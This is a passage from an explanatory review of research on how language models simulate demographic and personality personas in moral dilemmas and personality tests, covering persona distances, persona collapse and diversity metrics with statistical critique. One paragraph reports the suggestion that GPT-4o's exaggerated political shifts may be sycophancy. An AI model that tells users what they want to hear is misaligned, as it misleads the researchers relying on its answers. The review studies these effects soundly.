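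Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, made a similar comparison using dilemmas about self-driving cars. They told a model that it was, say, a conservative person or a progressive one, and had it decide 10,000 cases in each role. From the choices they calculated nine AMCEs, each the average weight of one attribute such as youth. They then measured the distance between two opposite personas with the formula that bin Ahmad and Takemoto used to compare models with people, and did the same for the corresponding groups of people in the original Moral Machine data:

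| Personas or groups compared | People | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older and younger | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Women and men | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Western and Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Conservative and progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Less and more educated | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Not religious and very religious | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
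| Higher and lower income | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

People with different politics hardly differ on these dilemmas, but GPT-4o's political personas differ four times as much. The personas differ mainly on social status. GPT-4o tended to save people of higher status when it played a conservative and people of lower status when it played a progressive. No human group reversed any of the nine preferences.

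GPT-4o exaggerates some differences between people but understates the effect of age. It made almost the same choices with an older persona as with a younger one, although age divides people more than anything else in the table. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would conclude that politics matters a great deal in these dilemmas and age hardly at all, when the reverse is true.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the political shift could be a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But the prompt asked for a conservative or a progressive, so the model was right to shift in that direction, though it shifted too far. This may be partly because the prompt specified only the person's politics. A real conservative who faces one of these dilemmas is also someone's daughter, a driver and perhaps a nurse, and may not think about politics at all. Writing about conservatives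 and progressives also focuses on their disagreements, so a model trained on it may overestimate how often they disagree.

The smaller distances in the table deserve little weight, because chance differences always increase the distance, but chance can't easily explain the distances of 0.48 and 0.81. Llama 2's figures are the least reliable, since Oh and Demberg found that the same 7-billion-parameter model often reversed its preferences when the options had different labels. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 date from 2023 and this version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to the models of late 2026.

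### Disputed conflicts and 500 personas

Car dilemmas give a persona little to respond to beyond a few attributes of the victims. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) instead used 131 everyday relationship conflicts from an existing collection of r/AmItheAsshole posts. They chose conflicts in which equal numbers of people had blamed the poster and the other party, and had GPT-4o shorten each to about 200 words.

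Four models then judged the conflicts as 500 personas. Each persona combined an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a political ideology and one Big Five personality trait set to high or low. The models rated blame from 1 (the author is clearly at fault) to 5 (the others clearly are), so the even human split corresponds to an average of 3.

The persona's ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right ones most. Open and agreeable personas were more lenient, and conscientious ones were harsher. Age had a smaller effect, with older personas blaming the author slightly more. Social class had no significant effect on GPT-4o's ratings.

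Personas changed how much a model blamed the author, but usually not which side it leaned towards. In GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas had a mean below 3, whatever its politics or personality. Without a persona, the three models averaged 2.86, 2.63 and 2.61. The fourth model, Qwen3, averaged 3.15 and more often blamed the others.

Further tests with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick help to put the size of these effects in context:

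| Mean rating | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.86 | 2.61 |
| With personas, judging as an observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| With personas, options in reverse order | 2.59 | 3.05 |
| With personas, imagining being the author | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| With personas, imagining being the other party | 1.82 | 2.28 |

On average, adding personas moved the ratings by only 0.14 points in GPT-4o and 0.10 in Llama. When the models were told which party they were, the ratings differed by about 1.5 points between the two sides. In Llama, reversing the order of the options had a larger effect than adding personas and removed the lean towards blaming the author. That lean may therefore be partly a preference for whichever option came first.

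The wording of the personas may also have inflated the effect of personality. The high-openness prompt described the model's views as liberal, and the low-openness prompt described it as tending to be conservative, so the two differed in politics as well as personality. The description of low agreeableness included immorality and selfishness, so a model that judged differently after reading it was responding to a moral description as much as a personality trait. The instructions also required the model to reflect every aspect of its identity in its judgement, which few people would try to do when reading about a quarrel between friends.

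Liu and colleagues point out that many of the differences between personas run in the same direction as those psychologists have found between people. For example, older adults tend to judge accidental harm more severely. But the original posts did not include the age or politics of the people who judged them, so Liu and colleagues could not check whether the differences were as large as those between real groups.

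In a second experiment, personas that disagreed about a conflict debated it for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. The probability the models gave to their chosen rating typically rose from about 75% at the start to 99% at the end, with little difference between groups. This happened whether or not the persona had changed its position. People with different characters would probably not all become so certain after a few exchanges.

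### Differences between real groups

A model could get the size of the differences between groups of people wrong, for example by exaggerating them all, and still rank those differences correctly. It would then give the most different answers for the groups that disagree most. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, June 2026) tested this.

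They began with human data from the Moral Machine and from OpinionQA, a set of survey questions on social and political issues. They defined groups by up to four attributes, such as gender, education, income and religion, and measured how far apart each pair of groups was in its answers. They selected the pairs that disagreed strongly, had a model answer as a member of each group, and measured how far apart the model's two sets of answers were. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the human distances and the model's distances over all the selected pairs:

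| | Moral Machine | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-72B, base | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | −0.29 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | −0.30 | −0.26 |

A model would score close to 1 if it ranked the differences between groups in the same order as the human answers do. On the moral dilemmas, no model scored above 0.09. A correlation of −0.30 means that pairs of groups that disagreed more in the human answers tended to disagree slightly less in the model's answers.

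However, the method makes low correlations likely. It selects only pairs that disagree strongly, which narrows the range of the human distances and so lowers the correlation. Groups defined by four attributes can also be small, and small groups differ a lot by chance. A search for the largest disagreements will pick up many of these chance differences, which no model could predict. Both problems would push a true positive correlation towards zero. They do not explain why several correlations are clearly negative, but the paper does not report how many pairs it used or how uncertain the figures are. It also gives the two Llama models the same correlation on OpinionQA to four decimal places, which may be a mistake.

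Kim and colleagues' figures show the same pattern without this selection. Across the seven pairs of groups in their table, the correlation between the human distances and the model's is −0.43 for GPT-4o, −0.22 for GPT-3.5 and −0.19 for Llama 2. Seven pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, and politics and age strongly influence the result. Still, the two studies used different groups and mostly different models, and neither found a strong positive correlation on moral dilemmas.

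Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe their result as flattening human differences, while Kim and colleagues describe theirs as exaggerating them. The two results are compatible because a correlation does not depend on the overall size of the differences. GPT-4o flattened age and exaggerated politics, and both errors lower the correlation.

The attributes in a persona mattered more than the length of its description. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues added more than a thousand tokens of detail to ten personas without changing their attributes, the personas' agreement with human moral choices hardly changed. The best persona's agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.78, and the worst persona's stayed at 0.43. Political identity and income were often part of the combinations that matched people badly, but one of the Qwen models matched them well on moral dilemmas when the persona combined gender and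 politics, so an attribute that works badly in one combination may work well in another.

### Playing the right person

If the model in the invented table had swapped all its ratings as the student with those it gave as the army officer, R would still be 3 and S would still be 1.05. The distance between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas would also stay the same if they traded answers, and so would the correlations in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study if the two groups in each pair traded answers. These measures can therefore show that a model responds to a persona, but not that it answers as such people do.

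Testing whether a persona improves the simulation requires comparing it with the people it describes, which Kim and colleagues also did. Without a persona, GPT-4o's choices were 0.85 from those of people in general. When it played a progressive, its choices were 1.16 from those of real progressives, about as far as random choices would be. Real progressives differ so little from everyone else on these dilemmas that GPT-4o without a persona was probably no more than 0.97 from them, so the persona made the simulation of progressives worse.

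Over all 14 personas, GPT-4o's average distance from the matching group was 0.87, so personas brought no overall gain. GPT-3.5's answers came closer to people's with 13 of the 14 personas. They did so with both older and younger personas, and with both male and female ones. Having any persona at all seems to have helped, perhaps by moving the model away from its usual answers as an assistant, so the improvement is weak evidence that it captured how the groups differ. This is consistent with Binz and colleagues' finding that participants' real details hardly improved predictions of their responses.

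How much this matters depends on what the persona is for. A character in a game only has to be consistent and distinct from the others, and R and S are sensible measures of that. Exaggerated politics may make the character easier to recognise. In a simulated survey, the same exaggeration creates a political divide that the public doesn't have, and the researcher can discover the error only by asking real conservatives and progressives.

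## Why a model can look uniform on personality and varied on moral dilemmas

A simulated population can also fail because its members are too similar. A researcher may write a thousand different personas and get answers that could have come from a few dozen people, even though each answer looks plausible for its persona. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this persona collapse on a personality test and on moral dilemmas. The model with the most uniform answers on the personality test gave the most varied answers to the moral dilemmas.

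To build the personas, Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, religion, job, hobbies and criminal record, and discarded 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent. Each model answered two sets of questions as each of the remaining 1,144 personas. One was the BFI-44 personality test, for which answers from 2,058 people served as the human reference. The other was the 131 relationship conflicts from Liu and colleagues' study, which the models rated on the same five-point scale of blame. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these conflicts.

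The study covered ten models when it appeared in April 2026, and a revision in October covers eight. Most are open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Several had extra training for role-play, including CoSER-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on literary characters.

### Four measures of variety

The simplest measure is the *effective number of options*, which shows how much of the five-point scale a population uses. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers that choose option k, a standard formula is

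N<sub>eff</sub> = 1/Σp<sub>k</sub>².

The measure equals 5 if the answers are spread evenly over all five options and 1 if they are all the same. CoSER-Llama-8B answered "3" (neither agree nor disagree) to 83.7% of the personality items. If the rest of its answers were split evenly between 2 and 4, the result would be 1/(0.837² + 0.0815² + 0.0815²) = 1.40. The paper reports 1.36 for this model and 3.69 for people.

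The other measures treat a respondent's answers as the coordinates of a point, so that respondents who answer alike lie close together. *Coverage* is the share of people who have at least one simulated respondent nearby:

Coverage = (number of people j with a persona within distance r<sub>j</sub>) / (number of people),

where r<sub>j</sub> is the distance from person j to their k-th nearest neighbour among the other people. Suppose that five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for extraversion and that k is 1, so every r<sub>j</sub> is 1. If all the personas score 3.2, they are near only the people who score 3 and 4, and Coverage is 0.4. If half of them score 1.2 and half 4.8, they are near everyone except the person in the middle, and Coverage is 0.8.

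That second population has high Coverage but contains only two kinds of persona. The *Hopkins statistic* detects such clustering:

H = Σw / (Σw + Σu).

w is the distance from a randomly chosen location to the nearest persona, and u is the distance from a persona to the nearest other persona. In the example, every persona has an exact duplicate, so u is always 0 and H is 1. H is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and 0.57 for people's answers to the personality test.

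A population can also be spread out and still vary in only one way, as in the example, where every difference lies along a single line. *Local intrinsic dimension* estimates the number of independent directions in which respondents differ from those most like them. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2<sup>m</sup>. The higher the dimension, the more of a point's neighbours lie near the outer edge, at almost the same distance. The usual estimate is therefore

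m = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ<sub>j&lt;k</sub> ln(T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>j</sub>) ]<sup>−1</sup>,

where T<sub>j</sub> is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and k is 20. People's personality answers have a dimension of 14.4.

### Opposite results for two models

CoSER-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, show the conflict most clearly:

| | People | CoSER-Llama-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
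| Personality: effective options | 3.69 | 1.36 | 2.98 |
| Personality: Coverage | 1 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Personality: Hopkins statistic | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Personality: dimension | 14.4 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Dilemmas: effective options | – | 4.27 | 1.20 |

People's Coverage is 1 because the sample is compared with itself, and a new sample of 1,144 people would score somewhat lower. Qwen3-4B had the highest Coverage of any model on personality, but all 1,144 of its personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. CoSER-Llama-8B used most of the scale on the dilemmas, and its answers had the highest dimension of any model, 45.3.

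Xiao and colleagues conclude that a researcher who tests a model on one task can be badly wrong about how varied its answers are on another, and their figures clearly support this. But all these measures count differences between answers without identifying what produced them, so they don't show that CoSER-Llama-8B simulates a varied population when the questions are moral.

### Uniform answers that still follow the persona

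The personas' descriptions include levels of the Big Five traits, such as high extraversion or low agreeableness. Xiao and colleagues therefore also measured *fidelity*, or how well the personas' scores on the personality test follow those levels, with 1 being a perfect match. CoSER-Llama-8B scored 0.80 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.81, so the model that answered "3" to almost everything followed its personas about as well as the one with varied answers.

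This is possible because a few departures from "3" are enough to put the personas in the right order. The test has eight items on extraversion. A persona that answers "3" to six of them and leans one point towards extraversion on the other two scores 3.25, while one that leans one point towards introversion on two items scores 2.75. The population looks very uniform, but the small differences between personas are mostly in the right direction.

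### What random answers would look like

CoSER-Llama-8B's large differences on the dilemmas may not depend on the persona at all. One way to check is to work out what the measures would show if the persona had no effect.

If 1,144 respondents rated each of the 131 dilemmas by rolling a five-sided die, the squared distance between two of them would average 4 on one dilemma and about 524 over all 131, which is a distance of about 23. Few pairs would be far from this average. A respondent's twentieth-nearest neighbour would be about 20.5 away and the nineteen nearer ones about 20.1, only some 2% closer. With these distances, the formula gives a dimension of about 48. If the middle ratings were somewhat more popular, so that respondents effectively used about 4.3 options, the dimension would be about 46.

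CoSER-Llama-8B had the highest dimension in the study, 45.3, which an approximate calculation puts at roughly the value chance would produce. Its Hopkins statistic on the dilemmas was 0.48, also close to the value for random points.

The personality test has a similar case, and there the model's answers can be compared with people's. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play version of the Chinese model MiniMax-M2, had an effective 4.49 options and a dimension of 22.3 in the April version, more than people on both measures. Random answers to 44 questions would give a dimension of about 23 or 24. The model's fidelity was only 0.41 and its Coverage 0.06, so hardly any of the people had a persona near them. Random answers rarely resemble a real person's, because people who say they are talkative seldom also say they are quiet. Without the human answers, MiniMax-M2-Her would have looked like the most diverse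 model on personality, and the dilemmas have no human answers to compare with.

Randomness could explain a high dimension, but these measures would look the same if the 26 attributes combined differently for every dilemma, so that a persona's rating of one quarrel did little to predict its rating of the next. Asking each persona the same question again would show which explanation is right. However, Xiao and colleagues describe repeated samples only for a third task, in which the personas introduced themselves. Their moral data appear to contain one rating per persona and dilemma, so a persona's influence on any one rating can't be separated from noise.

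### How much politics explains

The moral ratings can still show whether groups of personas differ on average. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in ratings that group membership accounts for. It is 0 if all the groups have the same average and 1 if the groups differ but all personas within each group give the same rating.

In a finite sample R² is almost never exactly 0, because even groups formed by drawing lots have slightly different averages. With g groups and N respondents, chance alone gives an expected value of

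E(R²) = (g − 1)/(N − 1).

The personas fall into four ideological groups, left or right combined with liberal or communitarian, so chance alone would give a share of 3/1143, or about 0.0026. The October version reports shares from 0.002 to 0.005. The lowest is no more than random ratings would produce. Subtracting the chance share from the highest leaves about 0.0024, so ideology accounts for only about a quarter of 1% of the variation. If 0.005 is an average over all 131 dilemmas, it is probably too high to be due to chance alone.

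In the April version, MiniMax-M2 stands out with 0.014, which Xiao and colleagues describe as elevated political stereotyping. This value is about five times the chance value but accounts for only 1.4% of the variation.

Their finding about gender needs the same caution. They write that Claude Haiku 4.5 compresses its moral judgements around gender, because gender accounts for 57% of what the demographic attributes explain. But politics, gender, country and social class together explain only about 1.2% of the variation in its ratings, so gender alone explains about 0.7%. This is more than expected by chance, but it would be hard to notice in any one persona's answers.

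The small share of variation that ideology explains in a model's judgements may be accurate. Kim and colleagues found that real conservatives and progressives hardly differed in their choices about self-driving cars, and politics may matter just as little when people judge a quarrel between flatmates. If so, a simulation in which ideology explained a lot would be less accurate.

### Why ideology mattered in an earlier study

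Liu and colleagues used the same 131 dilemmas and found that ideology and personality influenced blame most. They tested whether groups differed significantly but did not report how much of the variation the groups explained, so that share could still be close to zero.

With enough data, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. With 500 personas and 131 dilemmas, each model produces 65,500 ratings. If the test counted each rating separately, ideology would need to explain only about 0.012% of the variation to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even a difference that is easy to see on a chart can explain little of the variation. GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.19, so if the averages of the four ideological groups were evenly spaced over 0.3 points, ideology would still explain less than 1% of the variation.

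The studies' prompts also differ in ways that could make ideology matter more in Liu's. Liu's prompt told the model to reflect its whole identity, named ideology specifically, and asked for about 250 words of reasoning with the rating. A model that first writes a paragraph as an authoritarian conservative has more opportunity to judge like one. Xiao and colleagues also told the models to judge in line with their identity, but their question about the dilemma ended by asking for a single number.

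Liu's personas had six attributes and Xiao's had 26, so many more details besides ideology could influence the answers of Xiao's personas. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found evidence that adding attributes makes personas less distinct. They started with personas that specified only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and personal background. In the largest Qwen model they tested, the average distance between the model's internal activations for different personas fell by about 60% from the simplest descriptions to the richest. They measured those activations while the model answered questions about advertising, web design and lifestyle, so the effect on moral verdicts is an inference.

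The two studies also used different models, and Liu's were mostly much larger than Xiao's. Giving Xiao's models the six-attribute prompt would show how much of the contrast comes from the prompt. Until someone does this, every part of the explanation except the difference between statistical significance and effect size depends on guesswork.

### Other explanations for the reversal

Qwen3-4B may look varied on personality and uniform on morals because of how the personas are described. A description that includes "high extraversion" almost tells the model whether the persona is talkative, but it gives no information about who is to blame when a friend cancels a holiday. A small model could copy the trait levels into the personality test and then give nearly every persona the same verdict on a dilemma. This is an inference from the prompts, but it is easy to test by removing the Big Five levels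 from the descriptions and repeating the personality test.

That explanation doesn't account for CoSER-Llama-8B, which had the same descriptions and still answered "3" most of the time. Its extra training for role-play may have made it more likely to give neutral self-ratings. On the personality test, it used an effective 1.36 options, compared with 3.36 for Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary assistant of the same size. Qwen3-32B used 3.23, while CoSER-Qwen-32B, a version with similar role-play training, used 2.35. Training on fiction could plausibly have this effect, because characters in novels rarely answer questionnaires about themselves. But MiniMax-M2-Her's role-play training was associated with wider use of the scale, so the tendency isn't common to all role-play models. A simple preference for the digit 3 can't explain it either, because 3 was also the neutral answer on the dilemmas, where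 CoSER-Llama-8B used most of the scale.

The different system messages are another possible cause. The one before the personality test described the model as "a helpful assistant acting out a specific persona", while the one before the dilemmas introduced a role-playing game. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that models' output was less random when they wrote as the assistant than in other roles. If CoSER-Llama-8B reacts in the same way, the difference in prompts explains some of the contrast between its personality and moral results. Swapping the two messages would show how much of the contrast they explain.

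The choice of dilemmas may also have contributed to the variation, because human votes on all of them were evenly split. A model that is undecided about such a dilemma will spread its probability over several ratings, which will make its personas seem to disagree. But Qwen3-4B's ratings of the same dilemmas hardly varied, so an even human split doesn't necessarily make a model's answers vary.

The votes also provide a little human data for comparison. Qwen3-4B clearly fails to match human variation on at least 17 dilemmas, where its personas all gave the same rating but people divided evenly. CoSER-Llama-8B's answers may be closer to the human spread, but random answers would also come close on evenly divided dilemmas. Dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees would be more informative. If CoSER-Llama-8B's personas varied just as widely when asked about someone who had stolen from a friend,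 the variation would have little to do with moral disagreement.

### Fidelity and caricature

Models that followed the personality descriptions closely tended to exaggerate them. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues compared the personas assigned a high level of a trait with those assigned a low level:

d = (mean score of high personas − mean score of low personas) / standard deviation within the groups.

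These are results from the April version. The role-play models appear below the ordinary models they correspond to:

| | Fidelity | d | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95 | 13.7 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.56 |
| HER-32B | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.49 |
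| MiniMax-M2 | 0.95 | 15.7 | 0.55 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.06 |

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6, while personality researchers consider a d of 2 between groups of people very large. Xiao and colleagues explain that the easiest way to ensure the high personas score above the low ones is to push the two groups to opposite ends of the scale. They call this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity.

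A d of 2 is too strict a standard here, because the groups differ by design. If researchers compared the most extraverted fifth of people with the least extraverted fifth, and scores followed a bell curve, d would be about 6. To reach Claude's and Qwen3-32B's 13.7, they would have to compare the top and bottom 2.5%. So a d of 6 or 7 isn't obviously a caricature of someone "high" or "low" in a trait, but a d of 13.7 means that the model's scores for the two groups are very extreme, or that everyone with the same label gets nearly the same score. d can't distinguish between these because it is the ratio of the gap between groups to the spread within them.

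Some of the polarisation comes from the personas. Most people are near the middle on most traits, so a population described mainly as high or low would be more divided than a human sample even if a model played every member perfectly. Drawing the trait levels from real people's scores would remove this difference and make Coverage a fairer test.

In the April results for all ten models, those with higher fidelity generally also had higher Coverage (a rank correlation of about 0.57), so the trade-off doesn't extend to Coverage. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest fidelity and the second-highest Coverage. A researcher who picks a model because it follows personas well is likely to get exaggerated personalities, but not necessarily a narrower range of them.

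### Role-play training and reasoning

Coverage was lower in every role-play model than in its ordinary counterpart, so training for role-play did not make the populations more like people. Among the Qwen models, coverage was 0.64 in Qwen3-32B, 0.56 in CoSER-Qwen-32B, which was trained on examples of role-play, and 0.49 in HER-32B, which was also trained with *reinforcement learning* (trying out answers and learning from the scores they receive).

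The same training made the personalities less extreme, halving d from Qwen3-32B to HER-32B, but hardly changed fidelity (0.94 to 0.92). Xiao and colleagues also note on the project's website that reinforcement learning restored some of the dimension lost in the earlier stage, and HER-32B's dimension (6.9) is higher than the original Qwen3-32B's (5.1). Whether role-play training helps therefore depends on which property the researcher cares about. MiniMax-M2-Her is the clearest failure because its d is low (1.1) and its answers barely follow the persona.

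Creating more personas didn't fix the collapse either, and switching off reasoning made little difference in the one model tested this way. Qwen3-32B had 3.23 effective options, a fidelity of 0.94 and a d of 13.7 with and without reasoning. Its Coverage was 0.66 with reasoning and 0.63 without. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, not in its reasoning.

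This is a broad conclusion to draw from one model. The match is also so exact that it is worth checking whether the setting changed what the model wrote. If it did, the result may reflect the test more than reasoning in general, because a model needs no reasoning to link high extraversion with being talkative.

### Repeated answers from models and people

The self-introductions show how much repetition can reveal. Each persona introduced itself three times, and Xiao and colleagues measured features of the texts such as their length, the variety of their vocabulary and the number of hedging words. They then calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation that comes from differences between personas:

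ICC = (MS<sub>between</sub> − MS<sub>within</sub>) / (MS<sub>between</sub> + (n − 1) MS<sub>within</sub>),

where the two MS terms are the mean squares, a measure of variation, between personas and within one persona's texts, and n is the number of texts per persona. An ICC of 1 means that a persona's texts always have the same features and only other personas' texts differ. An ICC of 0 means that knowing the persona doesn't help to predict them.

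MiniMax-M2-Her wrote the most varied introductions, often acting out a scene with stage directions instead of stating who the persona was. Its average ICC was 0.17, so about 83% of the variation was noise. Claude Haiku 4.5's introductions looked much more alike, and 29% of them opened with the heading "A Proper Introduction". Yet they contained more information about who was speaking. Claude Haiku 4.5's ICC was 0.43, the second highest of the ten models, and it mentioned more of its personas' attributes than any other model.

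Moral ratings could differ in the same way without it showing. Suppose that in one model a fifth of the personas always rate a dilemma 1, another fifth always rate it 2, and so on up to 5, while in another model every persona picks a rating at random. With one answer per persona, both models have five effective options. If asked again, personas in the first model always repeat their rating, while personas in the second repeat theirs one time in five. The ICC is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

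Costa and colleagues separated variation within personas from variation between them by repeating every question ten times. The same design would be feasible here, since asking 100 of the personas about all 131 dilemmas ten times each would take 131,000 answers, fewer than the 149,864 needed for one round with all 1,144 personas. Even the existing ratings could show whether some personas are generally harsher than others. If each rating were drawn at random, with every value on the scale equally likely, a persona's average over 131 dilemmas would have a standard deviation of only 0.12. If a persona's average lay half a point from the rest, its description would almost certainly be influencing the ratings.

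Researchers would need human ratings to answer the questions that repetition can't. If people with recorded ages, politics and personalities judged the same 131 conflicts, researchers could calculate Coverage for the dilemmas and see whether a dimension of 45 is far too high. They could also compare how large a share of the variation politics explains in people and in a model. Some of those people would need to judge the conflicts twice, because people also contradict themselves on hard cases and a simulated population with no noise would be too consistent.

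The study includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, so its results may not apply to them. Costa and colleagues' steadiest models hardly changed their ratings when asked again, though they were run at a low temperature. Differences between personas in such a model can't be mere noise, but they can still be too small or fit the wrong people. The study also includes no base models, which Xiao and colleagues leave to future work. Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions on the same personas would show whether post-training causes the collapse or the collapse is already present when the model has only learned to predict text.
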